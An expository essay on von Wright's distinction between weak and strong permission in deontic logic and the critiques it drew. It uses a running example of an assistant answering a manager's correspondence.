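# Weak and strong permission in von Wright's deontic logic and in norms for AI agents

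## Obligation, prohibition and permission in deontic logic

An act can be permitted because no rule forbids it or because someone with the authority to decide has allowed it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright named these weak and strong permission in his book *Norm and Action* (1963). The difference matters wherever an agent has to work out what it may do from a limited set of instructions.

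Suppose an assistant, human or software, answers a manager's correspondence. The manager has forbidden the assistant to reply to journalists but has never mentioned invitations. A conference invites the manager to speak and asks for an answer by noon. If the manager had said "you may accept invitations for me", the assistant would check the calendar and accept. Without that permission, accepting would still break no rule, but a careful assistant would try to reach the manager first, because the manager may never have thought about invitations.

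Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and about related notions. For example, if you are obliged to return a friend's car by noon, it follows that you may not fail to return it by noon (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006). The name comes from a Greek word for what is binding. McNamara, in the handbook survey *Deontic Logic*, credits the philosopher Ernst Mally with a symbolic system published in 1926. It failed because one could prove in it that something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case. Continuous research began only in 1951, when von Wright published a paper in the journal *Mind*.

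### The operators O, P and F

O(a) means that the act a is obligatory, F(a) that it is forbidden, and P(a) that it is permitted. If a is accepting an invitation, not-a is not accepting it.

Obligation and prohibition can each be defined in terms of the other. Forbidding the assistant to answer journalists is the same as obliging it not to answer them. So F(a) is equivalent to O(not-a), and O(a) is equivalent to F(not-a). Logicians therefore need only one of the two symbols, and they usually drop F.

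In *Deontic Logic*, a reprint of the 1951 paper, von Wright (1957) left only permission undefined. He called an act forbidden if it is not permitted. For example, theft is not permitted, so we must not steal. He called an act obligatory if its negation is forbidden, which makes O(a) shorthand for not-P(not-a). It follows that P(a) is equivalent to not-O(not-a), the first of the logical laws the paper lists. This means that an act is permitted just when there is no obligation to leave it undone.

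The paper calls an act "indifferent" if both doing it and not doing it are permitted. Smoking is indifferent in a smoking compartment, whereas in a non-smoking compartment only not smoking is permitted. Permission is wider than indifference because obligatory acts are permitted but not indifferent.

Later logicians reworked the 1951 system into what they call standard deontic logic. Its letters stand for sentences ("the assistant accepts the invitation"), where von Wright's stood for names of kinds of act. Its usual presentation leaves O undefined and obtains the other notions from it. For permission the change of starting point makes no difference:

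| Status of a | Von Wright, 1951 | Standard deontic logic |
|---|---|---|
| permitted | P(a), undefined | not-O(not-a) |
| forbidden | not-P(a) | O(not-a) |
| obligatory | not-P(not-a) | O(a), undefined |
| optional ("indifferent" in 1951) | P(a) and P(not-a) | not-O(a) and not-O(not-a) |

In not-O(not-a), the inner negation applies to the act, so not-a means that the assistant does not accept the invitation. The outer negation applies to the whole statement, so the formula means that the assistant has no obligation to leave the invitation unaccepted. The absence of an obligation is an odd thing for a manager to grant, and much of the later dispute about permission starts from that oddity.

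Standard deontic logic adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. One axiom carries obligation along a conditional: if O(a → b) and O(a), then O(b). The rule makes every theorem obligatory, mostly for technical convenience (von Wright had declined in 1951 to count that as a truth of logic). The remaining axiom excludes conflicting obligations:

O(a) → not-O(not-a)

Put the definition of permission into the right-hand side and the axiom becomes O(a) → P(a), so whatever is obligatory is permitted.

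Von Wright had argued for the same principle in 1951. If an act and its negation were both forbidden, the act would be both obligatory and forbidden, because forbidding the negation makes the act obligatory. He thought that ordinary usage does not allow both words for one act, so any given act is permitted or its negation is. However, the step from "obligations do not conflict" to "the obligatory is permitted" depends on the definition of P. Someone who thinks a permission has to be given could agree that the manager's orders never conflict and still ask whether the manager also gives a permission with each order.

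Possible-world models assign to each world a non-empty set of acceptable worlds. At a given world, a is obligatory, written O(a), if it holds in all the worlds acceptable from that world, and permitted, written P(a), if it holds in at least one of them.

### Why every act is either permitted or forbidden

People do make promises that they cannot jointly keep, and some logicians reject the no-conflict axiom on that account. Dropping it would not help the assistant. Take the statement "a is permitted or a is forbidden" and write both halves in terms of O:

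not-O(not-a) or O(not-a)

This has the form "not-X or X", which is true in propositional logic for any X. The proof uses no axiom about obligation, so the result holds however much those axioms are weakened, as long as the definition of permission stays the same. It also holds in the models, where accepting the invitation is permitted if the assistant accepts it in at least one acceptable world and forbidden if there is no such world. Together with the ban on conflicts, this makes every act exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden.

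Nothing the manager has said obliges the assistant not to accept invitations. If O(not-a) is true only where someone has imposed the obligation, it is false here, and P(a) is true. But P(a) would also be true if the manager had said "you may accept", so the formula does not distinguish between two situations in which a sensible assistant would behave differently.

Standard deontic logic does not allow for gaps, which are acts to which a system's norms give no status. How much this matters depends on what the logic is meant to describe. It may be harmless in an account of what morality requires, since a person who believes that every act has some moral status, whether or not anybody has pronounced on it, has no use for gaps. Legislators and managers, however, encounter them routinely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of storing someone's search data on a website, which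 may well have been legally undecided before any law dealt with the practice. According to the encyclopedia, standard deontic logic was not designed to represent explicitly stated obligations and permissions. That seems fair, but it also means that the logic's P cannot, by itself, express what the manager did or did not tell the assistant.

A later paper shows exactly where the definition shuts the gap out. Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, split the equivalence between P(a) and not-O(not-a) into its two directions. He was discussing norms that hold under a condition. With the condition left out, the two directions are:

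P(a) → not-O(not-a): what is permitted is not forbidden.

not-O(not-a) → P(a): what is not forbidden is permitted.

Von Wright found it extremely plausible that whatever is permitted is not forbidden, since denying this would allow the same thing to be both. He found the converse, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, much less obvious, and doubted whether the meanings of the two words could make it true. If a logician keeps only the first principle, an act can be permitted, forbidden or neither, so accepting the invitation can be neither. Von Wright thought systems of this sort were certain to be of interest, and cited his own *Norm and Action* as containing one.

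### Prescriptions, acts and forbearances

"Neither permitted nor forbidden" makes sense only relative to somebody who might have permitted or forbidden the act, and the formulas of 1951 cannot represent such a person. Von Wright partly recognized this at the time. Near the end of the paper he remarked that he had treated statements of obligation and permission as "absolute", and that one could also make them relative to a moral code, or study statements of the form "x permits y to do A". *Norm and Action* includes the giver and the receiver of a norm from the start. The book is mainly about prescriptions, which are commands, prohibitions and permissions that an agent issues to other agents. Prescriptions include the laws of a state but not advice, requests or warnings.

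In the chapter *The Analysis of Norms* von Wright takes a prescription apart into six components. Four of them are enough to describe the manager's case. The *character* of a prescription depends on whether the thing in question ought to, may or must not be done. The *content* is the thing itself. The *authority* is the agent who issues the prescription, and the *subject* is the agent to whom the authority addresses it. So "you may accept invitations for me" has a permissive character, accepting invitations as its content, the manager as its authority and the assistant as its subject. (The other two components are the condition of application, which has to hold if there is to be an opportunity for doing the thing, and the occasion, usually a place or a stretch of time.)

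The authority that issues a prescription may be an individual, a state, a magistrate or a corporation. The subject may be one named individual or everyone who fits a description, as in von Wright's example "Children under 12 must not work the lift".

In his later system, von Wright uses only two symbols for the character of a norm, O for "must" and P for "may". "Must not" has no symbol of its own because a command to do something is a prohibition on leaving it undone, and vice versa. He leaves open whether "may" can be similarly reduced to "must not", so he keeps P as a separate symbol. His 1951 system used the same letters but stipulated that each could be defined in terms of the other.

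The content of a norm can be an act or a forbearance, and here too von Wright came to think his first system was too crude. In 1951 he had said that an agent performs the negation of an act if and only if he does not perform the act. The negation of repaying a loan, for example, is not repaying it. Taken literally, this means that someone who never borrowed anything performs the act of not repaying. In the *Preface* to *Norm and Action*, he asks whether the negation sign in front of an act meant simply that nobody does it, that an agent leaves it undone when he has an opportunity to do it, or that an agent undoes it.

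In the chapter *Act and Ability*, von Wright says that an agent forbears to do a thing on a given occasion if and only if he can do it and in fact does not. Nobody can forbear to close a window that is already closed, because it cannot then be closed. Likewise, nobody forbears to change the weather, because nobody can change it. Actively preventing something is also distinct from forbearing, since a person who holds shut a door that would otherwise swing open is doing something.

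An assistant who is locked out of the mailbox neither accepts the invitation nor forbears to accept it. An assistant who has access but overlooks the message does forbear, because the definition requires ability but not awareness. Von Wright builds on this weakest sense of the word, though he mentions stronger ones which require that the agent knows of the opportunity, decides against taking it, or even feels tempted. He also counts an unsuccessful attempt at something within the agent's ability as a forbearance. He more or less admits that this sounds strange, but it means that whenever an agent has both the ability and the opportunity to do a thing, the agent either does it or forbears to do it. If not-a is read as forbearing to do a, it is itself a mode of conduct, which an authority can command or permit just as it can a. F(a), or O(not-a), is then an obligation to forbear.

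The acts and forbearances that form the content of norms are generic. Murder is a generic act, for example, and the murder of Caesar is an individual instance of it. An authority therefore permits or forbids a kind of act, which its subjects carry out or leave undone on particular occasions.

When von Wright wrote *Norm and Action* (1963), it was common to view permission as merely the absence of a prohibition. He says in the book that he had accepted this view in earlier publications, but he now rejects it as a serious error. The one reason he states is that nobody can list all the kinds of act there could be.

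## Weak and strong permission in Norm and Action

In about a page of *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright uses the impossibility of listing all acts to show that an act can be not prohibited even though nobody has permitted it. His distinction between weak and strong permission comes from this argument.

### The inventory argument

No inventory of acts can be complete, because new kinds of act arise as people learn new skills and change their institutions. Von Wright says that nobody could get drunk before somebody had discovered how to distil alcohol. This overlooks beer and wine, which are not distilled, but tobacco, which he mentions a few lines later, would illustrate the same point. His other example is adultery, which depends on an institution and so cannot be committed in a promiscuous society.

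When a new kind of act appears, an authority may feel a need to consider whether to order, permit or prohibit it, as a legislator might with alcohol or tobacco. But for every authority, there will always be a great many acts whose status it never cares about. The argument depends more on this claim than on the claim about inventories, because a manager could overlook one of an assistant's possible tasks even if they formed a short, finite list. Without an inventory, though, an authority who regulates acts one kind at a time cannot solve the problem even by being thorough.

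Von Wright concludes that it is reasonable to divide acts into those that are subject to norm by a given authority and those that are not, or not yet. Acts subject to norm are permitted, prohibited or commanded. The authority has not forbidden the remaining acts, so it cannot accuse someone who does one of breaking the law. In that sense one can call the act permitted, even though the authority has not permitted it.

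### The two definitions

If we decide to call acts permitted merely because they are not forbidden, von Wright says, we should distinguish two kinds of permission:

- An act is permitted in the *weak* sense if it is not forbidden.
- An act is permitted in the *strong* sense if it is "not forbidden but subject to norm".

A strongly permitted act is by definition not forbidden, so it is also weakly permitted. The converse fails for acts about which the authority has made no norm. In the earlier example, accepting the invitation is weakly permitted from the start. If the manager tells the assistant "you may accept invitations for me", accepting it also becomes strongly permitted. Logicians still use both terms, and *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) describes them as well-known notions.

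Weak permissions, according to *The Analysis of Norms*, are "not prescriptions or norms at all". A prescription needs an authority to issue it, and nobody issues a weak permission. Someone who calls an act weakly permitted is reporting that no prohibition against it exists. If an authority has never issued anything, every act is therefore weakly permitted.

Von Wright also explains strong permission more informally, saying that, roughly, an act is strongly permitted if the authority has considered its normative status and decided to permit it. He adds that the authority need not be aware of having permitted the act, because the permission may follow logically from other norms the authority has issued. For this he needs an account of how one norm can follow from others, which he gives three chapters later.

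### Permissions that nobody has issued

Ordinarily, a conclusion follows from premises if it must be true whenever they are. Prescriptions are neither true nor false, so von Wright asks which norms can exist together, rather than which statements can be true together.

He begins by looking for the negation of a norm. "You ought not to open the window" might be a prohibition on opening it, a permission to leave it closed, or a report that nobody has ordered you to open it. The report is not a norm, so von Wright sets it aside. He also rejects the prohibition. It already has to serve as the negation of the permission to open the window, and he wants every norm to have exactly one negation and to be the negation of its own negation. That leaves the permission to leave the window closed. In general, a norm and its *negation-norm* have opposite characters and opposite contents:

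| Norm | Negation-norm |
|---|---|
| O(a), a command to do a | P(not-a), a permission to forbear |
| O(not-a), a prohibition on a | P(a), a permission to do a |

The relation holds in both directions, so O(a) is also the negation-norm of P(not-a).

Norms are *compatible* if, in any circumstances in which they apply, it is logically possible to obey all the commands together and to use each permission individually. On this definition, permissions never conflict with one another. A permission to open a window is compatible with a permission to leave it closed, even though nobody can use both at once, because the holder may choose. But nobody can use a permission to accept invitations while obeying a prohibition on accepting them. Von Wright calls norms *absolutely* incompatible if they conflict under every condition in which they apply, as a norm and its negation-norm do.

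It is less clear why an authority could not issue both anyway. Von Wright thought this question much more serious than any technicality of deontic logic, since there can be no logic in a field where everything is possible. He imagines a man who carries a whip and walks with another man on a rope. When they pass an object, the master can drive the other man towards it, pull him back, let him go to it or let him turn away from it. These actions correspond to a command, a prohibition, a permission to do something and a permission to forbear. If a second master ties on his own rope and pulls back while the first drives forward, the masters are in conflict, but neither is irrational. If a single master drives and pulls at the same time and says he wants both results, we will think he is joking or mad.

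Incompatible norms can therefore coexist if they come from different authorities, but not within one *corpus*, von Wright's term for a set of prescriptions with the same authority. He admits that logic alone does not show that they cannot coexist within a corpus. That claim depends on the idea that an authority has a coherent will, and one may doubt whether a parliament or a large company always has one.

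Von Wright uses these notions to define entailment. A consistent set of norms entails a further norm if and only if the set is absolutely incompatible with that norm's negation-norm. To test whether a manager's norms entail a permission to do a, we add a prohibition on a and check whether the assistant could still obey every command and use each permission. If this is impossible whenever the prohibition applies, the manager has permitted a.

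The definition yields a short proof that whatever is obligatory is permitted:

1. Suppose that the corpus contains the command O(a).
2. The negation-norm of P(a) is the prohibition O(not-a).
3. Whenever O(a) and O(not-a) both apply, the subject either does a or forbears, and so disobeys one of them.
4. O(not-a) is therefore absolutely incompatible with O(a), and O(a) entails P(a).

A permission does not entail a command. P(a) would entail O(a) only if P(a) were incompatible with P(not-a), and permissions are always compatible with one another.

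Von Wright thus derives O(a) → P(a) without the definition of P on which standard deontic logic relies. On his account, a manager who orders something also permits it, even without stating the permission. A sceptic might object that he has built this result into his definition of entailment, which treats an act as permitted if the authority cannot forbid it without inconsistency. But that condition is considerably stronger than the authority's not having forbidden the act. Once the manager has ordered the assistant to accept, it is hard to see what further permission the assistant could need.

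Other derived permissions are less obvious. Suppose the manager orders the assistant to write to every conference organizer, and also permits the assistant to make only one contact with each, by letter or by telephone. Together, these two norms entail a permission to write without telephoning, although neither does so alone. If the manager prohibited writing without telephoning, the assistant, who must write, would always have to telephone as well, and could never use the permission to make only one contact.

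Von Wright describes derived norms as commitments of the lawgiver. By this he means that a lawgiver who cannot consistently forbid an act has in fact already permitted it, not that the lawgiver ought to permit it. On his view, the permission belongs to the corpus just as the original norms do.

### Why silence does not entail permission

The manager has forbidden replies to journalists but said nothing about invitations. By the same test, this corpus entails neither a permission to accept invitations nor a prohibition on accepting them. We could add the prohibition, since the assistant can obey it along with the ban on replying to journalists, so the corpus does not entail the permission. Adding the permission instead would also be compatible with the corpus, so it does not entail the prohibition either. A corpus can therefore lack both a norm and its negation-norm, although it cannot contain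 both.

Von Wright reaches this result differently. He argues that if one member of each pair always had to exist, permission would be the mere absence of a prohibition, a view he has already rejected. This argument will not persuade anyone who still holds that view. The test with the added prohibition is better evidence, although it too relies on his definition of entailment. Even if one member of each pair did have to exist, that would not tell us which, since one could infer a prohibition from the missing permission as easily as a permission from the missing prohibition. Von Wright compares his negation of norms with negation in intuitionist logic, whose followers deny that either a proposition or its negation must always be true.

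### What counts as being subject to norm

The definition of strong permission depends on the phrase "subject to norm", and its application is not always obvious. The statuses of accepting an invitation (a) come out as follows, if the manager has issued only what the left-hand column shows:

| The manager's norm | Weakly permitted? | Strongly permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| none about invitations | yes | no |
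| "You may accept": P(a) | yes | yes |
| "Accept": O(a) | yes | yes |
| "You need not accept": P(not-a) | yes | no |
| "Do not accept": O(not-a) | no | no |

A commanded act is subject to norm and, in a consistent corpus, not forbidden. It is therefore strongly permitted, even though the agent is not free to omit it, and although it may sound odd to say that the manager "decided to permit" what the manager insisted on.

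The case of "you need not accept" is harder. The manager has permitted only the forbearance, so accepting is not strongly permitted. Von Wright says that acts subject to norm are permitted, prohibited or commanded, and the manager has done none of these things to the act of accepting. Dealing with the subject of invitations therefore cannot be enough to make accepting them subject to norm. If it were, accepting would be strongly permitted, since it is not forbidden. Permission not to accept also cannot entail permission to accept, because a prohibition on accepting itself entails permission not to accept. In ordinary conversation "you need not" often suggests "but you may", but a listener who draws that conclusion is relying on what speakers usually intend.

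A new act may also fall under an old general permission. *The Analysis of Norms* allows a prescription to hold for an unlimited number of occasions. Suppose the manager gave permission to accept speaking invitations before anyone held conferences by video, and an invitation to speak by video now arrives. Accepting it is probably strongly permitted. Von Wright treats a permission to do one of several things, no two of which can occur under the same conditions, as equivalent to a set of separate permissions. His example is a permission to open a window or close it, which permits opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. Similarly, any given invitation is either to a talk by video or to a talk in person, and the manager's permission covers accepting it in either case. A new kind of act therefore does not always create a gap, because it may be subject to norm as soon as it becomes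 possible.

The case is different if only the way of doing the permitted thing is new. Suppose the manager has said "you may answer invitations", and the assistant later acquires software that can telephone the organizers and imitate the manager's voice. Letters and imitation calls are both available on the same occasion, so the rule about separate permissions does not apply. Von Wright says that a permission to do at least one of two such things often, but not necessarily, comes with permission to do each. If the manager also prohibited imitating his or her voice, the assistant could still use the permission to answer by writing a letter. The old permission therefore does not entail a permission to imitate, and the call is only weakly permitted.

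That seems right, but the same reasoning implies that the manager could also forbid letters without making the permission unusable, as long as some other way of answering remained. By the rules of entailment alone, a permission to answer does not permit any particular way of answering. A manager who says "answer them however you like" clearly means more than this, and would have to permit each method.

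*Sobre permisos en el derecho*, by Atienza and Ruiz Manero, reports a different difficulty with the phrase, found by the Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, who argue that von Wright gives two definitions of strong permission that are not equivalent. The official definition, "not forbidden but subject to norm", imposes two conditions, whereas his informal explanation requires only that the authority has permitted the act, expressly or by implication. If an authority both permits and forbids an act, the act is strongly permitted on the informal account but not on the official one. Atienza and Ruiz Manero see no justification for excluding such cases by definition. They think an important feature of issued permissions is that they can contradict a prohibition, which a mere absence of norms cannot do.

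Within von Wright's theory the two definitions agree. An act that is subject to norm and not forbidden must be either permitted or commanded, and a command entails a permission. Conversely, if the authority has permitted an act, a consistent corpus cannot also contain a prohibition on it. The definitions diverge only when a body of norms contains a contradiction, and von Wright does not count such a body as a corpus. Actual legal codes and rule systems contain contradictions, so for them it is safer to define strong permission as permission given expressly or by implication.

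### Objections to the premises

A general norm can regulate acts that nobody has listed. The Swedish philosopher Ryding (1982), in *Juridiska och moraliska tillåtelser* ("Legal and moral permissions"), uses this point against von Wright's claim that every authority leaves some acts unregulated. He observes that von Wright allows, on the next page, that a system may contain a norm permitting everything the system does not mention. Such a system has no unregulated acts, so the claim cannot hold for every authority.

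Ryding is right about the inconsistency, at least if neglecting an act means leaving it without a norm. But a weaker claim still holds, which is that an authority leaves gaps unless it has issued a norm general enough to cover whatever it has not thought of. That is enough for von Wright's distinction, because somebody still has to issue the general permission, and the manager in the example has not.

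The Danish legal philosopher Ross (1968) makes a more basic complaint in *Directives and Norms*, calling the argument obviously circular. Von Wright supposes that a legislator who meets a new kind of act may order, permit or prohibit it. But that already treats permitting as distinct from not prohibiting, which is what he set out to prove. Ross adds that legislators do not behave like this. He had never heard of a law passed to declare a new form of behaviour permitted, such as listening to the wireless. A legislator who sees no reason to interfere keeps silent. Every permissive rule he knew of made an exception to some prohibition, such as a rule allowing the owner of a rented house to enter it in certain cases when entry is otherwise forbidden.

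The charge of circularity is partly fair. "Subject to norm" means "permitted, prohibited or commanded", so the definition does not explain permissive norms to anyone who doubts that they exist. The argument works better as a description of what authorities visibly do. A manager who says "you may accept" has done something that a silent manager has not, whatever that amounts to. As for the wireless, legislators do sometimes have reason to permit what they have not clearly forbidden. Atienza and Ruiz Manero imagine a rule against indecent behaviour on beaches that leaves people unsure whether women may go topless. A norm that permits it removes the doubt, and some women will then go topless who would otherwise have avoided it. Atienza and Ruiz Manero concede, however, that a legislator could achieve the same by defining "indecent".

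Ross also sees a dilemma in von Wright's remark about considering an act and deciding to permit it. If the decision alone is enough, we have to say when a legislator who has passed no law has made up his mind. This is a good objection to the remark, but it does not affect the theory much, because *The Analysis of Norms* says near the beginning that promulgation is essential to every prescription. A legislator who has privately decided to tolerate smoking has therefore not yet permitted it. Derived permissions meet the requirement because, as von Wright puts it, their promulgation is "concealed" in that of other prescriptions.

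The premise that unregulated acts are not forbidden also looks doubtful in some settings. Ross remarks that von Wright's reasoning would make more sense if it were about family life. A six-year-old caught smoking can hardly defend himself by saying that his parents had never forbidden it. Ross is inclined to explain this without a special notion of permission. Children live under restrictions that are indefinite but very wide, so the lack of an explicit prohibition does not show that they are free to act.

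The same explanation could fit the assistant. A manager may expect an assistant to make no commitments in the manager's name without asking, but may never have said so because it seemed obvious. In that case accepting the invitation was forbidden all along and there was no gap. Von Wright's account implies instead that the assistant who accepts breaks no rule but acts without the manager's authority. Which account is correct depends on the working relationship. Ross's suggestion works well where such an expectation exists, but it would be strange to assume one every time somebody hesitates, since people also hesitate because they do not know what the other person wants.

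Ryding describes a case where an act is neither permitted nor forbidden, even from a lawyer's point of view. A new technology makes some act possible, and the legislature announces that it will decide later whether to criminalize it. If it does, it will punish everyone who has done the act since the announcement. Until the decision, the act carries no penalty, so it is not forbidden. But nobody who does it can be sure of going unpunished, so Ryding will not call it permitted either. Ordinary retroactive legislation is different, because the act is at each moment either permitted or forbidden, and the new law only changes which. He grants that hardly any legislature would issue such an announcement, but thinks the possibility alone shows that permission in law is not the absence of prohibition.

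By von Wright's definitions, the postponed act is weakly permitted because it is not forbidden. The example shows that weak permission can guarantee very little. Von Wright had said that the lawgiver cannot accuse someone who does an unregulated act of breaking the law. After Ryding's announcement, the lawgiver cannot make that accusation today but may be able to make it next year about the same act.

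Ryding gives a more ordinary example from Swedish tax law. A taxpayer may deduct expenses that are essential for earning an income, which can include the cost of a periodical. The regulations do not cover whether he may also deduct the cost of having it bound. A Swedish court allowed it, and Ryding thinks that the court created a new rule. Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, held that general principles of law settle even such cases, so an ideal judge could find the answer. Ryding replies that courts often disagree when the facts are certain, and he doubts that even a superhuman intelligence could derive a rule about bookbinding from general principles.

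Ryding does not think morality has gaps of this kind. A legislature decides an act's legal status, whereas a person who judges an act morally is trying to find out its moral status. Someone who comes to believe that an act was wrong must think it had been wrong all along. For Ryding, "a is morally permitted" therefore means only that there is no duty to forbear from a, as in standard deontic logic. The exception is a theory like William of Ockham's, on which the good is whatever God has commanded, because moral status then also depends on an authority's decisions. Ryding's view fits a remark in *The Analysis of Norms* that the problems about permission are more urgent for prescriptions than for other types of norm.

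Ryding also considers the distinction between weak and strong permission rather uninteresting for the law. Swedish law expressly guarantees freedom of speech but does not mention yawning. If a prosecutor charged one person with criticizing the government and another with yawning during a minister's lecture, a court would dismiss both charges without hesitation. Most unmentioned acts are unmentioned because everyone knows that they are lawful. The distinction may well be uninteresting for a criminal court, which only has to decide whether a defendant broke the law, but the assistant has to decide what to do before anyone has brought a charge.

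### Ross on whether permission is more than the negation of obligation

For Ross, obligation is the one fundamental category of norms, and permission to do a is just the absence of an obligation to omit a. Part of his defence is that a system consisting entirely of obligations is conceivable, but one consisting entirely of permissions would guide nobody, because being told what is permitted is useful only if something else is, or might have been, forbidden. He had also used a table of legal concepts, adapted from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld and built on this definition, for many years and had never met a legal use of "permission" that did not fit it.

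Ross even claims that von Wright reluctantly ends up sharing his view. According to Ross, after a long discussion in the chapter on deontic logic, von Wright identifies a permission to do something with the negation of an obligation to omit it. Ross misreads the chapter. For von Wright, the negation-norm of a prohibition is a permission, which is itself a norm that somebody must issue or that must follow from what somebody has issued. He distinguishes this permission from the absence of the prohibition, which he expressly declines to call the negation of the norm. He also says that a corpus may contain neither the prohibition nor the permission, which would make no sense if he had adopted Ross's definition.

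Von Wright also did not claim to have proved that permission is irreducible. In *The Analysis of Norms* he finds it attractive to define permission through prohibitions on interfering with the permitted act, though he does not know exactly how to formulate the definition. One can therefore agree with Ross that obligation is the basic notion and still deny that the absence of a prohibition amounts to permission.

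Much of the later dispute is about how much these two positions differ. Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, defends Ross against three replies by Alchourrón and Bulygin. One reply is that analysing permissions in terms of obligations does not show that permissions don't exist, just as analysing tables in terms of atoms does not show that tables don't exist. Monti answers that the comparison fails because nobody doubts that people use sentences containing "may", and the question is only whether a theory of norms needs permissive norms as a separate category.

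Another reply starts from Ross's view that permissions make exceptions to prohibitions. Making an exception cancels part of a prohibition, and nobody can cancel a prohibition by issuing another one, so there must be another kind of normative act. Monti accepts that there is such an act but calls it repeal. On this view, a legislator who says "hunting is now permitted" removes a norm from the system and need not replace it with a permissive norm. Alchourrón and Bulygin had come close to this view when they suggested, as Atienza and Ruiz Manero point out, that granting a permission and repealing a prohibition might be two descriptions of the same thing.

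The remaining reply concerns permissions given when there is no prohibition to repeal. It builds on a story by three other Argentine writers, Echave, Urquijo and Guibourg, which Atienza and Ruiz Manero reprint. A tribe without any norms elects a chief called Toro Sentado (Sitting Bull), whose first norm permits hunting on Tuesdays and Thursdays. He explains that he is not forbidding it on other days, and that he is not promising to go on allowing it either. The tribe disperses, feeling that the election was useless, since everyone had always hunted on any day they liked. Alchourrón and Bulygin continue the story by having the chief appoint a minister who may issue norms but may not repeal the chief's. The minister can now forbid hunting on Mondays but not on Tuesdays, so the permission has an effect that it would not have had if the chief had said nothing.

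Monti replies that the chief's words limit the minister's powers and do not regulate the hunters' conduct. They are therefore a rule of competence, which determines what norms an official can create. That may save Ross's claim that every norm of conduct imposes an obligation. But Monti also says there is no relevant practical difference between an expressly permitted act and one that is merely not forbidden, and this does not fit his own account. If permissions can repeal prohibitions and limit what officials may later forbid, an authority can use them to do things it cannot do by saying nothing.

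## What an explicit permission adds

Suppose the manager, who has never mentioned invitations, now tells the assistant "you may accept them". Accepting an invitation already broke no rule, so the permission must add something else. In *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright suggests that what it adds depends on how much the authority commits to, and he distinguishes degrees of strong permission.

### Toleration, right and claim

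In every strong permission, the authority at least declares that it will tolerate the act, which von Wright calls *toleration*. The manager does not care whether the assistant accepts conference invitations and will not interfere, but has not undertaken to stop others from interfering. A colleague who deletes the invitations first therefore breaks none of the manager's rules.

A permission becomes a *right* if the authority also prohibits others from hindering or preventing the permitted act. A manager who adds "and nobody else is to touch the invitations" gives the assistant a right. The right holds only against the people the prohibition addresses. If it addresses only the office staff, the assistant has no right against the conference organizer, who can still withdraw the invitation. An authority can protect a permission to forbear in the same way, by prohibiting others from compelling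 the holder to act.

A *claim* is stronger than a right because it requires others to enable the holder to act, not just to refrain from hindering them. An assistant who is locked out of the mailbox cannot use a right to accept invitations, even if nobody is hindering them. If the manager orders the computer department to provide access, the assistant has a claim relative to that department. Von Wright's example is a constitution that gives every citizen a "right to work". If Mr. X can find no employer with a job for him, the employers are not hindering him, but one may well say that his right is empty. The state could turn this right into a claim by commanding the employers, as a body, to ensure that anyone who wants to work has a job. Every claim is also a right, since people who must enable you to do something must not prevent you from doing it.

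Von Wright warns that his technical senses of "right" and "claim" do not cover everything the words mean in law. A creditor's claim to repayment, for example, is mainly about what the debtor must do, whereas a claim in von Wright's sense always includes a permission for its holder to act.

An act can be protected without being permitted. A company rule against tampering with colleagues' mail protects an assistant who accepts an invitation, whether or not the manager has ever mentioned invitations. It also protects the assistant's letter to a journalist, which the manager has forbidden. So prohibiting others from interfering with an act is not enough to make it permitted, even weakly. The assistant's right differs from these cases because the manager also tolerates the act.

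### Can permission be reduced to prohibitions?

Von Wright rejects the view that a permission is only the absence of a prohibition, then considers whether it is a special kind of prohibition, one against interfering with somebody's freedom. The Norwegian philosopher Knut Erik Tranøy had argued that permissions by their nature entail rights or claims. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that the law gives one person a permission only by imposing a duty on another. Kelsen's approach does not require giving up strong permission. *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective*, by Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor, uses his conception of norms to analyse it.

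A right adds a prohibition to toleration, and a claim adds a command. Von Wright infers that if any part of permission cannot be reduced to the other kinds of norm, it must be toleration. On his account, an authority that declares its toleration of an act may be either declaring an intention not to interfere or promising not to.

A manager who says only "I don't plan to stop you" is stating an intention, and can change it without breaking any norm. On this reading, a mere toleration is not a norm, so there is nothing to reduce.

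A promise is normative, and von Wright accepts that it can be defined using "must not". A manager who has promised not to interfere must not interfere. But the subject of this norm is the manager, not the assistant who received the permission. Since the manager is also the norm's authority, the permission becomes a prohibition that the manager has addressed to himself or herself. Earlier in the chapter, von Wright says that people give prescriptions to themselves only in an "analogical or secondary sense". If there are no such prescriptions, then permissions, on this reading, are not prescriptions. The norm that promises ought to be kept is ordinarily considered moral, so the promise reading also gives permissions what he calls "a peculiar moral flavour", which seems out of place in permissions such as parking permits.

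Attractive as he finds the reduction, he leaves the question undecided and keeps permission as an independent character of norms.

Neither reading quite fits the manager. If the manager says "you may accept" on Monday and reprimands the assistant on Tuesday for having accepted, the assistant can reasonably complain, but could not complain in the same way if the manager had merely reported a plan. Yet managers withdraw permissions all the time without breaking a promise. The manager seems to undertake not to hold acceptances against the assistant while the permission lasts. One can still express that as something the manager must not do, which favours the reduction but leaves von Wright's difficulty about the subject of the norm unresolved.

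### Permitting two subordinates to give conflicting orders

The difference between toleration and right affects organizations with several levels of authority. Von Wright works out how in *Norms of Higher Order*, a later chapter of *Norm and Action* about norms that regulate the issuing of other norms. He calls a permission to issue norms a competence norm, and the authority that receives it a sub-authority.

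Suppose a director permits the head of events to order the assistant to accept a certain invitation, and permits the head of finance to forbid the assistant to accept it. If both use their powers, the assistant has conflicting orders, each of which goes back to the director. Von Wright found it very puzzling whether the director has contradicted herself. The fact that she said "I permit you" to each of them doesn't settle whether she can really have given both permissions.

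His answer depends on the kind of permission. If the director only tolerates the two orders, she intends or promises not to interfere with either head. She can do that for both, because both heads can issue their orders even though the orders conflict. If the head of events has a right to give the order, however, the director has prohibited the head of finance from interfering with attempts to get the assistant to accept. Forbidding the assistant to accept would be such interference, so the head of finance cannot also have the director's permission to do it. One right is enough to produce this contradiction, even if the other permission is only a toleration.

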